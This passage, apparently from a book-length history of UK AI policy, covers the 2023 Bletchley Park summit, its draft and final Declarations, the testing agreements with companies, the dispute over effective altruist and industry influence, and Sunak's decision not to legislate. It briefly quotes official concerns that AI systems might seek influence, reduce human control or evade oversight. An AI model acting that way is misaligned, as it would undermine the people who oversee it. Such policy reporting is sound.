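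They also wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits. This is an odd risk to rank above a possible threat to human survival, but it matches the argument Donelan made for the Taskforce that April.

Journalists made the finding sound more official and more dramatic than it was. *No10*, a report in the London business newspaper City AM, ran under a headline saying that Number 10 could not rule out an existential threat. It also said the government's own scientists thought such a threat highly unlikely, when they had been reporting the view of many outside experts. Still, in seven months existential risk had moved from a box in a white paper to the opening summary of a government study.

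### From the leaked draft to the signed Declaration

British officials sent the other governments a draft communiqué dated 16 October and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of the draft to compare it with the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

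| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where the harm comes from | Models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Models' "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
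| Systems whose makers have most responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Measures of safety | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| Making AI safe | AI "must" be safe | AI "should" be safe |

In the Declaration, Sunak kept the word "catastrophic", which had made the news in October. The word "existential" does not appear. Most of the other changes softened the language slightly, but the change to the passage on control was important. In the draft, governments would have warned that AI systems might try to gain power for themselves. In the final text, they worried instead about "alignment with human intent". That phrase covers everything from a takeover to a program that misunderstands its instructions, so a government that thought a takeover far-fetched could still sign.

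It is unclear who asked for the change, and Clifford would not describe the negotiations to MPs. But the British probably had not changed their minds, because their discussion paper, published on 25 October, still contains almost the same words about systems seeking influence. The idea was still present in the British government in October 2025, when Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of possible future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library.

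Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined a year later. They promised to identify the risks they had in common, build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop their own policies in response and support a network of safety research. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous abilities. The Declaration set no specific actions or deadlines for governments, and it allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so the EU could continue with its AI Act while Britain had no equivalent law.

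Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. Its value was mostly diplomatic, since America and China had signed the same description of the danger at a time when they agreed on little else about technology. Sunak justifiably boasted about this in his closing remarks. He recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that "Some said, we shouldn't even invite China" and that others had said China would never agree to anything, and he declared both groups wrong.

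### The first day's roundtables

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park. They spent the first day in eight closed discussions, four about risks and four about what companies, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. Researchers from the Taskforce opened sessions with their early findings, many of which other scientists had not yet reviewed. One demonstration showed that a chatbot gave less ambitious advice to users whose messages suggested they were working class.

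The chairs' conclusions, collected in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), made more cautious claims about existing models than about future ones. In the misuse session, led by a Canadian minister, participants thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons. The group discussing unexpected leaps in ability, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted rigorous testing in secure conditions and worried that nobody could withdraw a dangerous open-source model.

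Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Her group agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and repeated almost word for word the British finding that nobody could rule one out for future models. British officials had evidently supplied this wording as well as the topic. But the participants went further than the October papers by suggesting that governments might need tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause".

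Donelan's own group, which discussed what companies should do, welcomed the safety policies that leading companies had published the week before at Britain's urging, but said that these policies did not replace the need for governments to "set standards and regulate". That conclusion, too, was awkward for her government, whose King's Speech six days later contained no AI bill.

### What the companies agreed to on testing

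On the second afternoon, Sunak chaired the smaller session, with ten other governments (counting the EU as one) and nine companies. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a young French company that favoured open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Sunak announced afterwards that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release.

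The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much vaguer than that. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments "plan" to invest in their own testing and "will plan to" develop shared methods. Companies accepted a responsibility to test their models, but no company promises in the statement to give a government access to one. Clifford nevertheless told MPs that anyone reading it would see that the developers had agreed to provide access for testing. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a little closer to his description, since it records that companies would "support" independent testing of their next models.

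Even by Clifford's account, the companies took on no legal duty. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

Perrigo asked on the day how this differed from the promise of early access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made in June. Sunak did not explain. The main difference was that the June promise covered only three companies and one government. Clifford also described a principle that testers should get a model in whatever form the public would. If the public could only chat with it, a chat interface was enough, but if the company planned to give the whole model away, testers needed the whole model.

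Clifford added that officials had not asked "at this stage" for model weights. TIME's account of the companies' refusal that summer is hard to reconcile with his statement unless he meant only requests that were still pending.

In the statement, governments accepted a role in ensuring external testing of the models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results with the countries where companies would sell them. For most frontier models, that gave the US government the leading role. Britain's access to American models rested mainly on AISI's separate arrangements with the companies, which the White House interrupted in September 2026. The Bletchley statement offered Britain little protection against this. It preserved governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens from models made elsewhere, but gave them no right to see a model first.

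Participants also raised stronger measures but left them for later summits. Several suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed that governments treat some models as dangerous until their makers had proved them safe, or start testing models during training. Britain published these ideas in its chair's summary without endorsing them.

### Bengio's report and the later summits

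While Sunak met the companies, Donelan and ministers from all the countries, including China, agreed to support a report on the state of the science. British officials had proposed the report in the papers that accompanied the October draft. Sunak compared it to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give governments an agreed account of the research before they argue about policy.

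Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, to lead work on the report, and provided the staff. Academics would write it, with advice from a panel that the participating countries nominated. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This made it easier for rival governments to support, since accepting a summary of the evidence did not commit them to anything.

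Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether such a report would be out of date as soon as 28 countries had agreed on it. Clifford replied that the organisers had chosen Bengio partly because he was willing to finish within six months, before the next summit. Bengio's group produced an interim version and then the full report, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as the work of 100 experts. Its advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the United Nations and the EU. The report was the clearest promise made at Bletchley Park because it had a named person, a deadline and a budget, and Britain could keep it without anyone else's permission.

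The governments also agreed to meet again, in South Korea after about six months and in France after a year. Clifford told MPs that both hosts had accepted the idea of a summit on AI safety, but that they would choose the subject. The French called theirs the AI Action Summit. It met in Paris in early 2025, and neither Britain nor the United States signed its declaration. India hosted the next one, in 2026, and gave more attention to what AI could do for poorer countries. Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that he was relaxed about the changing themes, though he conceded that Paris had moved away from the agenda set at Bletchley.

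### The verdicts and the Musk interview

Martin called the summit a very good idea, very well executed, but thought "summit" was the wrong word because it made Europeans expect exhausted leaders to argue over a binding text until four in the morning, whereas Bletchley Park was "more a conference". He found both the Declaration and the testing agreement thin on detail, but defended them by saying that the alternative to this summit was nothing, rather than a better summit.

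That is a rather low standard, and the claim is not quite right. The G7 had just published its own principles and code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, so diplomacy would have continued without Sunak, though without China and probably with less attention to testing.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill of the Institute for Government reached a similar but less flattering judgement. He thought that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that two weeks earlier the results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But he added that important guests had confirmed very late, and that the rest of the world had "humoured" Britain's wish to lead as much as embraced it. For CSIS, Frank called the summit a substantive contribution to governing AI. He slightly overstated one result when he wrote that delegates had resolved to define decisions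 that nobody should hand over to AI. The chair's summary records only that such decisions exist.

Some reporters thought the Americans had upstaged their hosts. Two days before the summit, Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. On the summit's first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London and announced an American safety institute. Martin argued that Sunak deserved some credit, because his deadline had pushed a superpower to act. The deadline may have affected the timing, but the order covered far more than frontier safety, and it is hard to believe that Washington wrote it for his summit. The comparison was still uncomfortable, because Sunak had only asked companies for promises in the same week that Biden imposed duties on them.

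All three commentators had doubts about Sunak's interview with Musk on the last evening, which took place in front of an audience for Musk's social network, X. Martin called the decision to do it "silly". Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential". Sunak asked for Musk's predictions and did not challenge his claims that work would become optional and that AI might replace human friends. He also sought Musk's approval for having invited China. Gill wondered whether Number 10 had needed to give up so much control to get the interview, and whether the spectacle devalued the prime minister's office.

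The interview weakened Sunak's claim that governments would now check the companies' work, because he had ended the summit by treating the owner of one of those companies as an unquestioned authority. It did not damage the agreements, which governments and companies had already made.

Gill also predicted that Britain's influence might already have peaked, because the United States and Europe would soon turn voluntary arrangements into regulation. He was wrong about the United States, where the Trump administration took office in 2025 and, in Sunak's account, regarded almost any talk of AI safety as an obstacle to growth. Because no American law replaced it, the informal testing that Sunak had promoted at Bletchley Park probably stayed useful for longer than Gill expected.

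## The dispute over whose advice the prime minister heard

In September 2023 Politico published a report by Laurie Clarke headlined "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". ("Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe.) Over the next few weeks, other critics of the summit made much the same complaint. They said a small, like-minded network and the AI companies had defined the problem for Sunak as a distant apocalypse, while people who studied the harm AI was already doing struggled to be heard.

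The critics agreed on little else. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, argued from the left that worries about existential risk had often drawn attention away from material harms and the enforcement of existing laws. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a polemic in a libertarian-leaning magazine, said "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It blamed money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency businessman convicted of fraud.

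Critics often combined the accusation that the effective altruism movement had got its people into government with the accusation that AI companies had got their way. The two need different evidence, because a movement that fears AI does not always want the same thing as the companies that sell it.

### Effective altruism and the Taskforce

Effective altruists use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many started by giving to global health charities, and a large part of the movement later decided that preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI was among the best ways to do good.

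The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, published an itemised list of links in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). The newspaper Byline Times ran a version, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), two days before the summit. Both focused on the same four people.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Documented ties |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Taskforce advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017; co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Taskforce partner |
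| David Krueger | Taskforce researcher | About $2.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce advisory board | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in three grants, and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board and organiser of the summit | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose backers included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |

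Christiano's position was the most awkward, because he was advising a government unit that had partnered with an organisation he had co-founded. DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, whose investments gave him a more obvious conflict, told a House of Lords committee that September that he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions", according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

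Some of the other links show less than the critics suggested. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million, but research grants normally pay for students, staff and computers. Google's support for Mila poorly explains Bengio's views, since he was calling for tighter control of the kind of research Google was doing. Byline Times also described effective altruism as centred on "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. That is only one part of the movement, and not what Krueger or Christiano did for a living.

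The Citizens left out more than half of the advisory board, including its three national security officials. Those officials would have been interested in whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon even without effective altruism. Their presence makes it unlikely that effective altruists controlled the board, but it does not refute the complaint that the board's expertise was narrow.

The dates are a bigger problem for the theory. Sunak announced the summit in early June, but the government did not announce the advisory board until September. Christiano, Krueger and Bengio could influence what the Taskforce studied, but they cannot have used those posts to turn Sunak towards extreme risks in May. They might have advised him informally before that, though The Citizens offered no evidence of this. The Citizens also did not mention Henry de Zoete or James Phillips, who had taken the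 danger seriously inside government and had come in through Dominic Cummings's circle.

Clifford is the exception, because he was involved from the start. TIME reports that he helped to design the Taskforce in spring 2023 and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He thought this made him useful because, he told the magazine, governments had protocols for talking to each other but until that year had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Citizens found nothing to show that he is an effective altruist. His ties were to investors and company founders, so his role better supports a charge of closeness to the industry.

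### The open letter and the guest list

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners complained in an open letter to Sunak that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". The organisers were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions; Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over technology. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the other signatories.

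The signatories cited workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime. They argued that dealing with present dangers would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that public bodies were themselves exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions, a subject that a summit about private companies' future models allowed the government to avoid.

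The unions were right about the guest list, since the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry as confirmed attendees, but no trade union. The complaint is only partly right for civil society, because the Mozilla Foundation, the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, all had places. So did Open Philanthropy, ARC and the Center for AI Safety. However, the session on testing was only for governments and companies, so the civil society groups at the summit did not take part in every decision.

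Clifford had explained in early October that Bletchley Park was small and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). That reasonably explains a short guest list, but not leaving out every union. Before the summit, Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* acknowledged the criticism of the event's narrow guest list and gloomy focus, but Gill thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

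The government mainly replied that it had listened elsewhere. Officials listed 24 events with partners including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute in a consultation summary, part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series. They said that hundreds of people took part, that ministers attended most of the events, and that participants raised bias, deepfakes and job losses. But officials published the summary on 31 October. By then they had set the programme, and they had planned to settle the Declaration's wording days earlier, so it is hard to tell whether the consultations changed anything.

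Critics got some of what they wanted. The Declaration named fairness, transparency and accountability among the issues governments had to address. Connected by Data acknowledged in its *Data Policy Digest* that the Declaration discussed existing uses and harms before frontier AI. It also noted Politico's observation that Kamala Harris's London speech echoed civil society's concerns. It had organised a panel of 11 members of the public, who followed the events held around the summit and made seven recommendations.

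Smaller AI firms had a different grievance. They were represented at Bletchley Park. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) classed 18 of the 34 technology companies there as larger, established firms, leaving 16 others. Half of all the industry guests had headquarters in the United States. Participants at the government's consultation events worried more about the cost of future rules than about invitations. They warned that complex regulation would favour the largest companies, which could afford to comply, and that Britain might end up with rules that suited large foreign firms. Clifford answered that only the few developers of the most powerful models should bear the heaviest checks. In 2023 neither those developers nor smaller firms faced any new legal duty of this kind.

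### The data ethics board

In September 2023, while Sunak was building up advice on future models, DSIT disbanded a board of eight experts that advised on AI already in use. It was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, created in 2018, which worked on matters such as the algorithms that public bodies used to predict welfare fraud. DSIT made no public announcement, and The Record noticed that officials had updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers.

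One member said they had learned at short notice, around August, that the board would close. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, said that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it. DSIT replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it would now draw on a wider group of experts, including some of them. If their terms had run out, "sacked" is too strong a word. But a pool of experts is a weaker check than a board, because officials can choose both the question and the person they ask, whereas the board's members had come through the normal public appointments process and kept minutes.

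Most of the evidence in The Record suggests that ministers had gradually lost interest in the centre before Sunak met the company heads, which makes it less likely that worries about extinction had pushed out worries about bias. The centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Its staff had once expected ministers to make it independent, perhaps by law, but earlier in 2023 the government had absorbed it into DSIT. Central government had made little use of the centre's standard for disclosing the algorithms behind public decisions, and the March white paper had not promoted it.

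Lawrence also disagreed with Hogarth about the substance, arguing that even if one accepted the idea of AGI, the practical question was what to regulate now. Another former member thought the Taskforce was preoccupied with long-term security problems that it had yet to define, while the centre had studied tools people were using. The two kinds of work need not compete, and the Taskforce hired some researchers on social harms. But with £100 million and direct access to the prime minister, it could make itself heard far more easily than the centre could.

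### Nick Clegg's complaint

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, thought Sunak was taking the warnings much too seriously. A former official told Dunn that Clegg had protested, "You're putting people off AI." This account relies on one unnamed person's memory, but it fits Clegg's public comments. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reported that Clegg compared the alarm to earlier moral panics over video games and bicycles, and warned against regulating too soon.

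Meta had a commercial reason to object. It gave away the weights of its main models, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If governments began stopping the release of dangerous models, Meta would have more to lose than a company that sold access to a chatbot running on its own machines. Meta's commercial interest doesn't make Clegg wrong, and some participants in the government's consultations also thought public fear was holding back the use of AI. They wanted ministers to talk more about its benefits. Michelle Donelan had argued in April that people would use AI more if they trusted it to be safe. Neither side measured how the summit affected people's willingness to use AI.

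The organisers did not exclude Clegg's view either. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, described a strong Meta presence, with Clegg making the political case for optimism and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, making the scientific one. Martin found that the gloomier view dominated some discussions but by no means all. The companies were lobbying for different things, so it is misleading to say that "the industry" got its way. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had unusual influence.

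### What the companies gained and gave up

There are two versions of the capture argument. According to The Citizens, the leading companies exaggerated the danger to get rules that would be too expensive for new rivals to follow. But Sunak introduced no such rules. The AI Now Institute's version, that talk of extinction distracted governments from the harms companies were already causing, fits better. The institute points out that Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision.

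Altman's change of position is a good reason to distrust what companies said about regulation in 2023. It does not show that they talked Sunak out of it. Ministers had decided against early legislation in the March white paper, eight weeks before the meeting in Downing Street, and that decision covered present harms too. The warnings about extinction therefore did not displace a planned law on automated hiring or lending, because there was no such plan. They may have made it easier for ministers to go on without one. (Company lobbying before the white paper is a separate possibility, and the dates of the later meetings say nothing about it.)

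Some of the most forceful warnings also came from people with no product to sell, such as Bengio, who worked at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google. Company heads had commercial interests that different messages could serve. Dunn reports that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and in November 2024 presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems. He may well have believed both messages, but each was also a good way for his company to stay close to the prime minister of the day.

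The companies benefited from the voluntary arrangement, which gave them free testing, access to Sunak and a reputation for responsibility. In return they let officials examine some unreleased models, published safety policies at Britain's request and accepted in public that governments should check their work. These were real concessions, since a government tester might find something embarrassing, but the companies could withdraw them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), although the White House was probably behind that decision.

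The clearest case of companies changing British policy in 2023 is their refusal to hand over model weights. Officials had begun by asking for much more than they got, so the refusal shows that the companies had bargaining power, not that they had persuaded officials to see the problem their way. The companies would have had that power over any government without a law to compel them.

To prove that companies shaped the choice of voluntary measures, one would want a draft in which officials proposed a legal duty, a company's objection to it, and a later version without the duty. Notes of meetings or advice to ministers might show the same thing. Sunak's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which gave the competition regulator new powers over the largest technology firms, gives an idea of such evidence. The firms lobbied against parts of the bill, and the government amended it in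 November 2023. Connected by Data, summarising Politico's report, wrote that Sunak had given in to some but not all of their demands.

That bill became law in May 2024, and the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's job at Anthropic lists it among his decisions affecting the AI sector. Sunak was evidently willing to impose legal duties on big technology companies, including some developing frontier AI, which counts against the idea that they could veto anything they disliked. Their influence over frontier AI policy is harder to trace, because there was no frontier AI bill whose amendments would record lobbyists' attempts to weaken it.

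### Later jobs at Anthropic

Critics have since drawn a new argument from the careers of the people involved. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, attended the meeting with the three company heads in May 2023 and got a job in Anthropic's external affairs team two years later. An *Advice Letter* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments records that he had applied for an advertised post. He told the committee that he had only observed the 2023 meeting, without speaking, and had no other dealings with Anthropic while in government. The committee saw limited risk that the job would look like a reward, but barred him from dealing with the government on the company's behalf for two years after he left Number 10.

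Sunak joined the company as an adviser in 2025, and Clifford followed in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. Clifford at first planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public research funder. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

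Officials had known about the job since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that they had agreed Clifford could stay at ARIA if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. On 6 September, four days after the job became public, Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, and McDonald let him stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the Guardian said pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, whereas Clifford presented the decision as his own.

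In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy*, Tom Darling, a campaigner on AI and work, called such moves a soft but insidious corruption of public life. He wants a legally binding gap between making policy for an industry and working in it. These jobs are poor evidence about what happened in 2023, because Anthropic was then a young company and nobody has shown that it promised anyone a post. They better support Darling's proposal, because officials who negotiate with Anthropic now can see that it hires people like them.

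## Sunak's decision not to legislate, October 2023 to July 2024

Sunak chose not to legislate on frontier AI and defended the choice in public. In July 2023 he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that "we can probably do lots of this without legislation". He thought the first stages might need only safety tests and access to the models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), quotes the exchange. He explained his reasons more fully a week before the Bletchley Park summit that autumn.

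### The speech of 26 October 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society, Sunak discussed AI's dangers first, though he said a speech about its opportunities would have been easier. He read out the extinction statement from May and warned that AI might help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons. He then told people not to lose sleep over the most extreme risks, which some experts thought would never arise.

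Sunak's answer to these dangers was "not to rush to regulate". He said that the government would, on principle, always start from a presumption in favour of innovation, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But he also said that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety, and they were competing to release the best models first. He argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. The new AI Safety Institute was meant to address all of these concerns.

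The two arguments have different implications for how long to go without a law. A presumption in favour of innovation supports waiting until there is evidence of harm, while the argument from ignorance gets weaker as AISI learns more. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the argument from ignorance was already weak. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called Sunak's view "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. His objection is a good one for biased hiring software, which researchers had studied for years, but less convincing for the next generation of frontier models, whose abilities even their makers could not predict.

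Not knowing what AI models can do is a poor argument against a narrow law on testing. An Act that made developers submit their strongest models for testing would not need to specify what the models could do, because the tests would be meant to find that out. Drafting one in 2023 would still have been risky, because officials were negotiating the terms of access with the companies, and an Act might have put the wrong terms into law. But Parliament could have left the technical details to regulations, which ministers can change more easily.

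Sunak's remark about homework is the hardest to reconcile with a permanently voluntary system, because companies could still lawfully refuse to let anyone else check their work. His premises therefore justify a delay, and probably a testing law at the end of it. He did not say when the delay would end or what would end it.

### The bill that the committee wanted

MPs had already asked for a bill, though not one aimed at the frontier companies. In an interim report in August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative former cabinet minister Greg Clark, called for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session of Parliament due to open that November. The report listed twelve challenges of governing AI, beginning with bias and ending with the threat to human life.

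The committee specified only one provision for the bill, the "due regard" duty on regulators that ministers had themselves proposed in the March white paper. Its main argument was that this would be the last session before a general election, after which it thought a new law unlikely until late 2025. By then, it argued, companies might already be following the EU's AI Act everywhere, and Britain would struggle to persuade anyone to adopt a different approach to regulation.

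The King's Speech of 7 November contained 21 bills, according to the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2023 King's speech?* (2023). None was about AI. Clark called this disappointing in a statement, *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), and warned that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard. Research Live's *UK risking being ‘left behind’ on AI regulation without new laws* (2023) reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought Britain might fall behind the United States and the EU.

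The next day Clark's committee questioned Matt Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology. Mian said there were "no current plans for legislation" because the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting the coming election, and Mian did not know. Clark replied that, with the technology changing so fast, it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed adjusting.

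Mian reasonably replied that Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection, so the law was already changing. Clifford added that most AI made old problems bigger rather than creating new ones. A medicine has to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it, and the medicines regulator may need more skilled staff but not a new statute. He made an exception for general-purpose AI, where he thought AISI could make a unique contribution. Existing regulators had least to offer in that area, and AISI had no legal powers.

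The government formally replied on 16 November. Ministers agreed with all twelve challenges but wanted to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks before legislating, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

### Donelan's case for waiting

On 13 December, Michelle Donelan gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a better argument for not legislating. She said that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain and that "we did not really have a year", because the next models would arrive within six months. AISI could already test models, while officials in Brussels had told her that their equivalent would not be fully working for two to three years.

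This is a good reason to start with voluntary testing, but it does not explain why ministers could not prepare a bill at the same time. Clark asked how a single clause about regulators could stifle innovation. Donelan did not really answer, saying instead that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that point alone and that every country would have to pass an AI law eventually. The modest duty in the white paper now had to wait for a larger bill whose contents nobody had decided.

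Donelan's officials were also confident in the regulators without having analysed gaps in their powers as thoroughly as they might have. The committee had asked for such an analysis in August. Donelan said the department had not done this "as formally" as Clark was suggesting, because AI changed so quickly that any analysis would soon be out of date. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, said officials were going through the regulators one by one, and that some regulators had first thought they needed new powers but decided they did not as they learned more. This may well be true, but the committee had no published analysis to check it against.

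Donelan proved partly right about timing. The session lasted less than seven months, so a large bill begun in November would probably have run out of time. The one-clause bill she rejected would have had a much better chance of passing.

### Lord Holmes's bill

On 22 November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords. It was a private member's bill, which is brought by an individual MP or peer rather than by the government. Such bills rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time.

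Holmes wanted a new AI Authority to work with existing regulators, monitor how well the rules worked and help set up "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have to appoint an AI officer, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Bill proposes an AI Authority*. The officer would be responsible for keeping the business's use of AI safe, ethical and non-discriminatory, and for making sure, as far as practicable, that its data was unbiased.

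Holmes's bill went much further than the committee's proposal, and in nearly the opposite direction from Clifford's. Clifford wanted the heaviest checks to fall on a few companies training very powerful models, while Holmes's bill would have required even a small recruitment agency that used AI to sort CVs to appoint an AI officer. The new authority it proposed might later have been useful for administering a testing law. But the government had already rejected both a new regulator and a one-clause bill, so it was never likely to adopt this one. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell before MPs could debate it because Parliament was about to dissolve for the election.

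### The February 2024 response

The UK government published its long-delayed response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. Ministers still declined to legislate and again put off the duty on regulators, saying that a system without one was more adaptable for now. But they also set out a case for binding rules on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which the March 2023 white paper had not done. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported that this was the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

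Officials explained the gap in the law with an invented example. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which has built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, although the firm knows least about the fault and can do least to fix it. The company that trained the model may not be liable at all. Hospital software built on the same model could have the same flaw, and a different regulator would face the same difficulty.

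They also acknowledged the weaknesses of voluntary measures. Competition to release better models might tempt companies to cut corners, commercial incentives did not always match the public good, and promises would be harder to police if more firms reached the frontier. Any future law would apply only to models above a threshold, which might combine the computing power used to train a model with its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers of those models might have to manage risks in a prescribed way, disclose information about their training data or change their corporate governance.

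However, ministers said they would consider such a law only if several conditions held:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- a legal duty would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

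Each of these is sensible, and most governments would ask similar questions before legislating. Together they made it easy to keep waiting, because the government set no deadline or measurable test for any of them and would judge for itself whether they had been met. It also started from a generous view of what the companies had promised. Officials wrote in the response that leading developers had "committed to sharing" their most powerful models with governments for testing, which is firmer than anything in the Bletchley Park statement.

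The third condition could have been the easiest to meet, because one important company's refusal to co-operate might have been enough. By May 2024 the committee was worried about reports that AISI was struggling to get access to unreleased models, but ministers did not treat those reports as a reason to legislate.

In the response, officials planned to consult experts over the summer on questions such as which models a law should cover, when it might be right to pause a model's development, and whether some abilities should limit a model's open release. They would publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024. They also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers, as the committee had asked the previous August.

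### Money for the regulators

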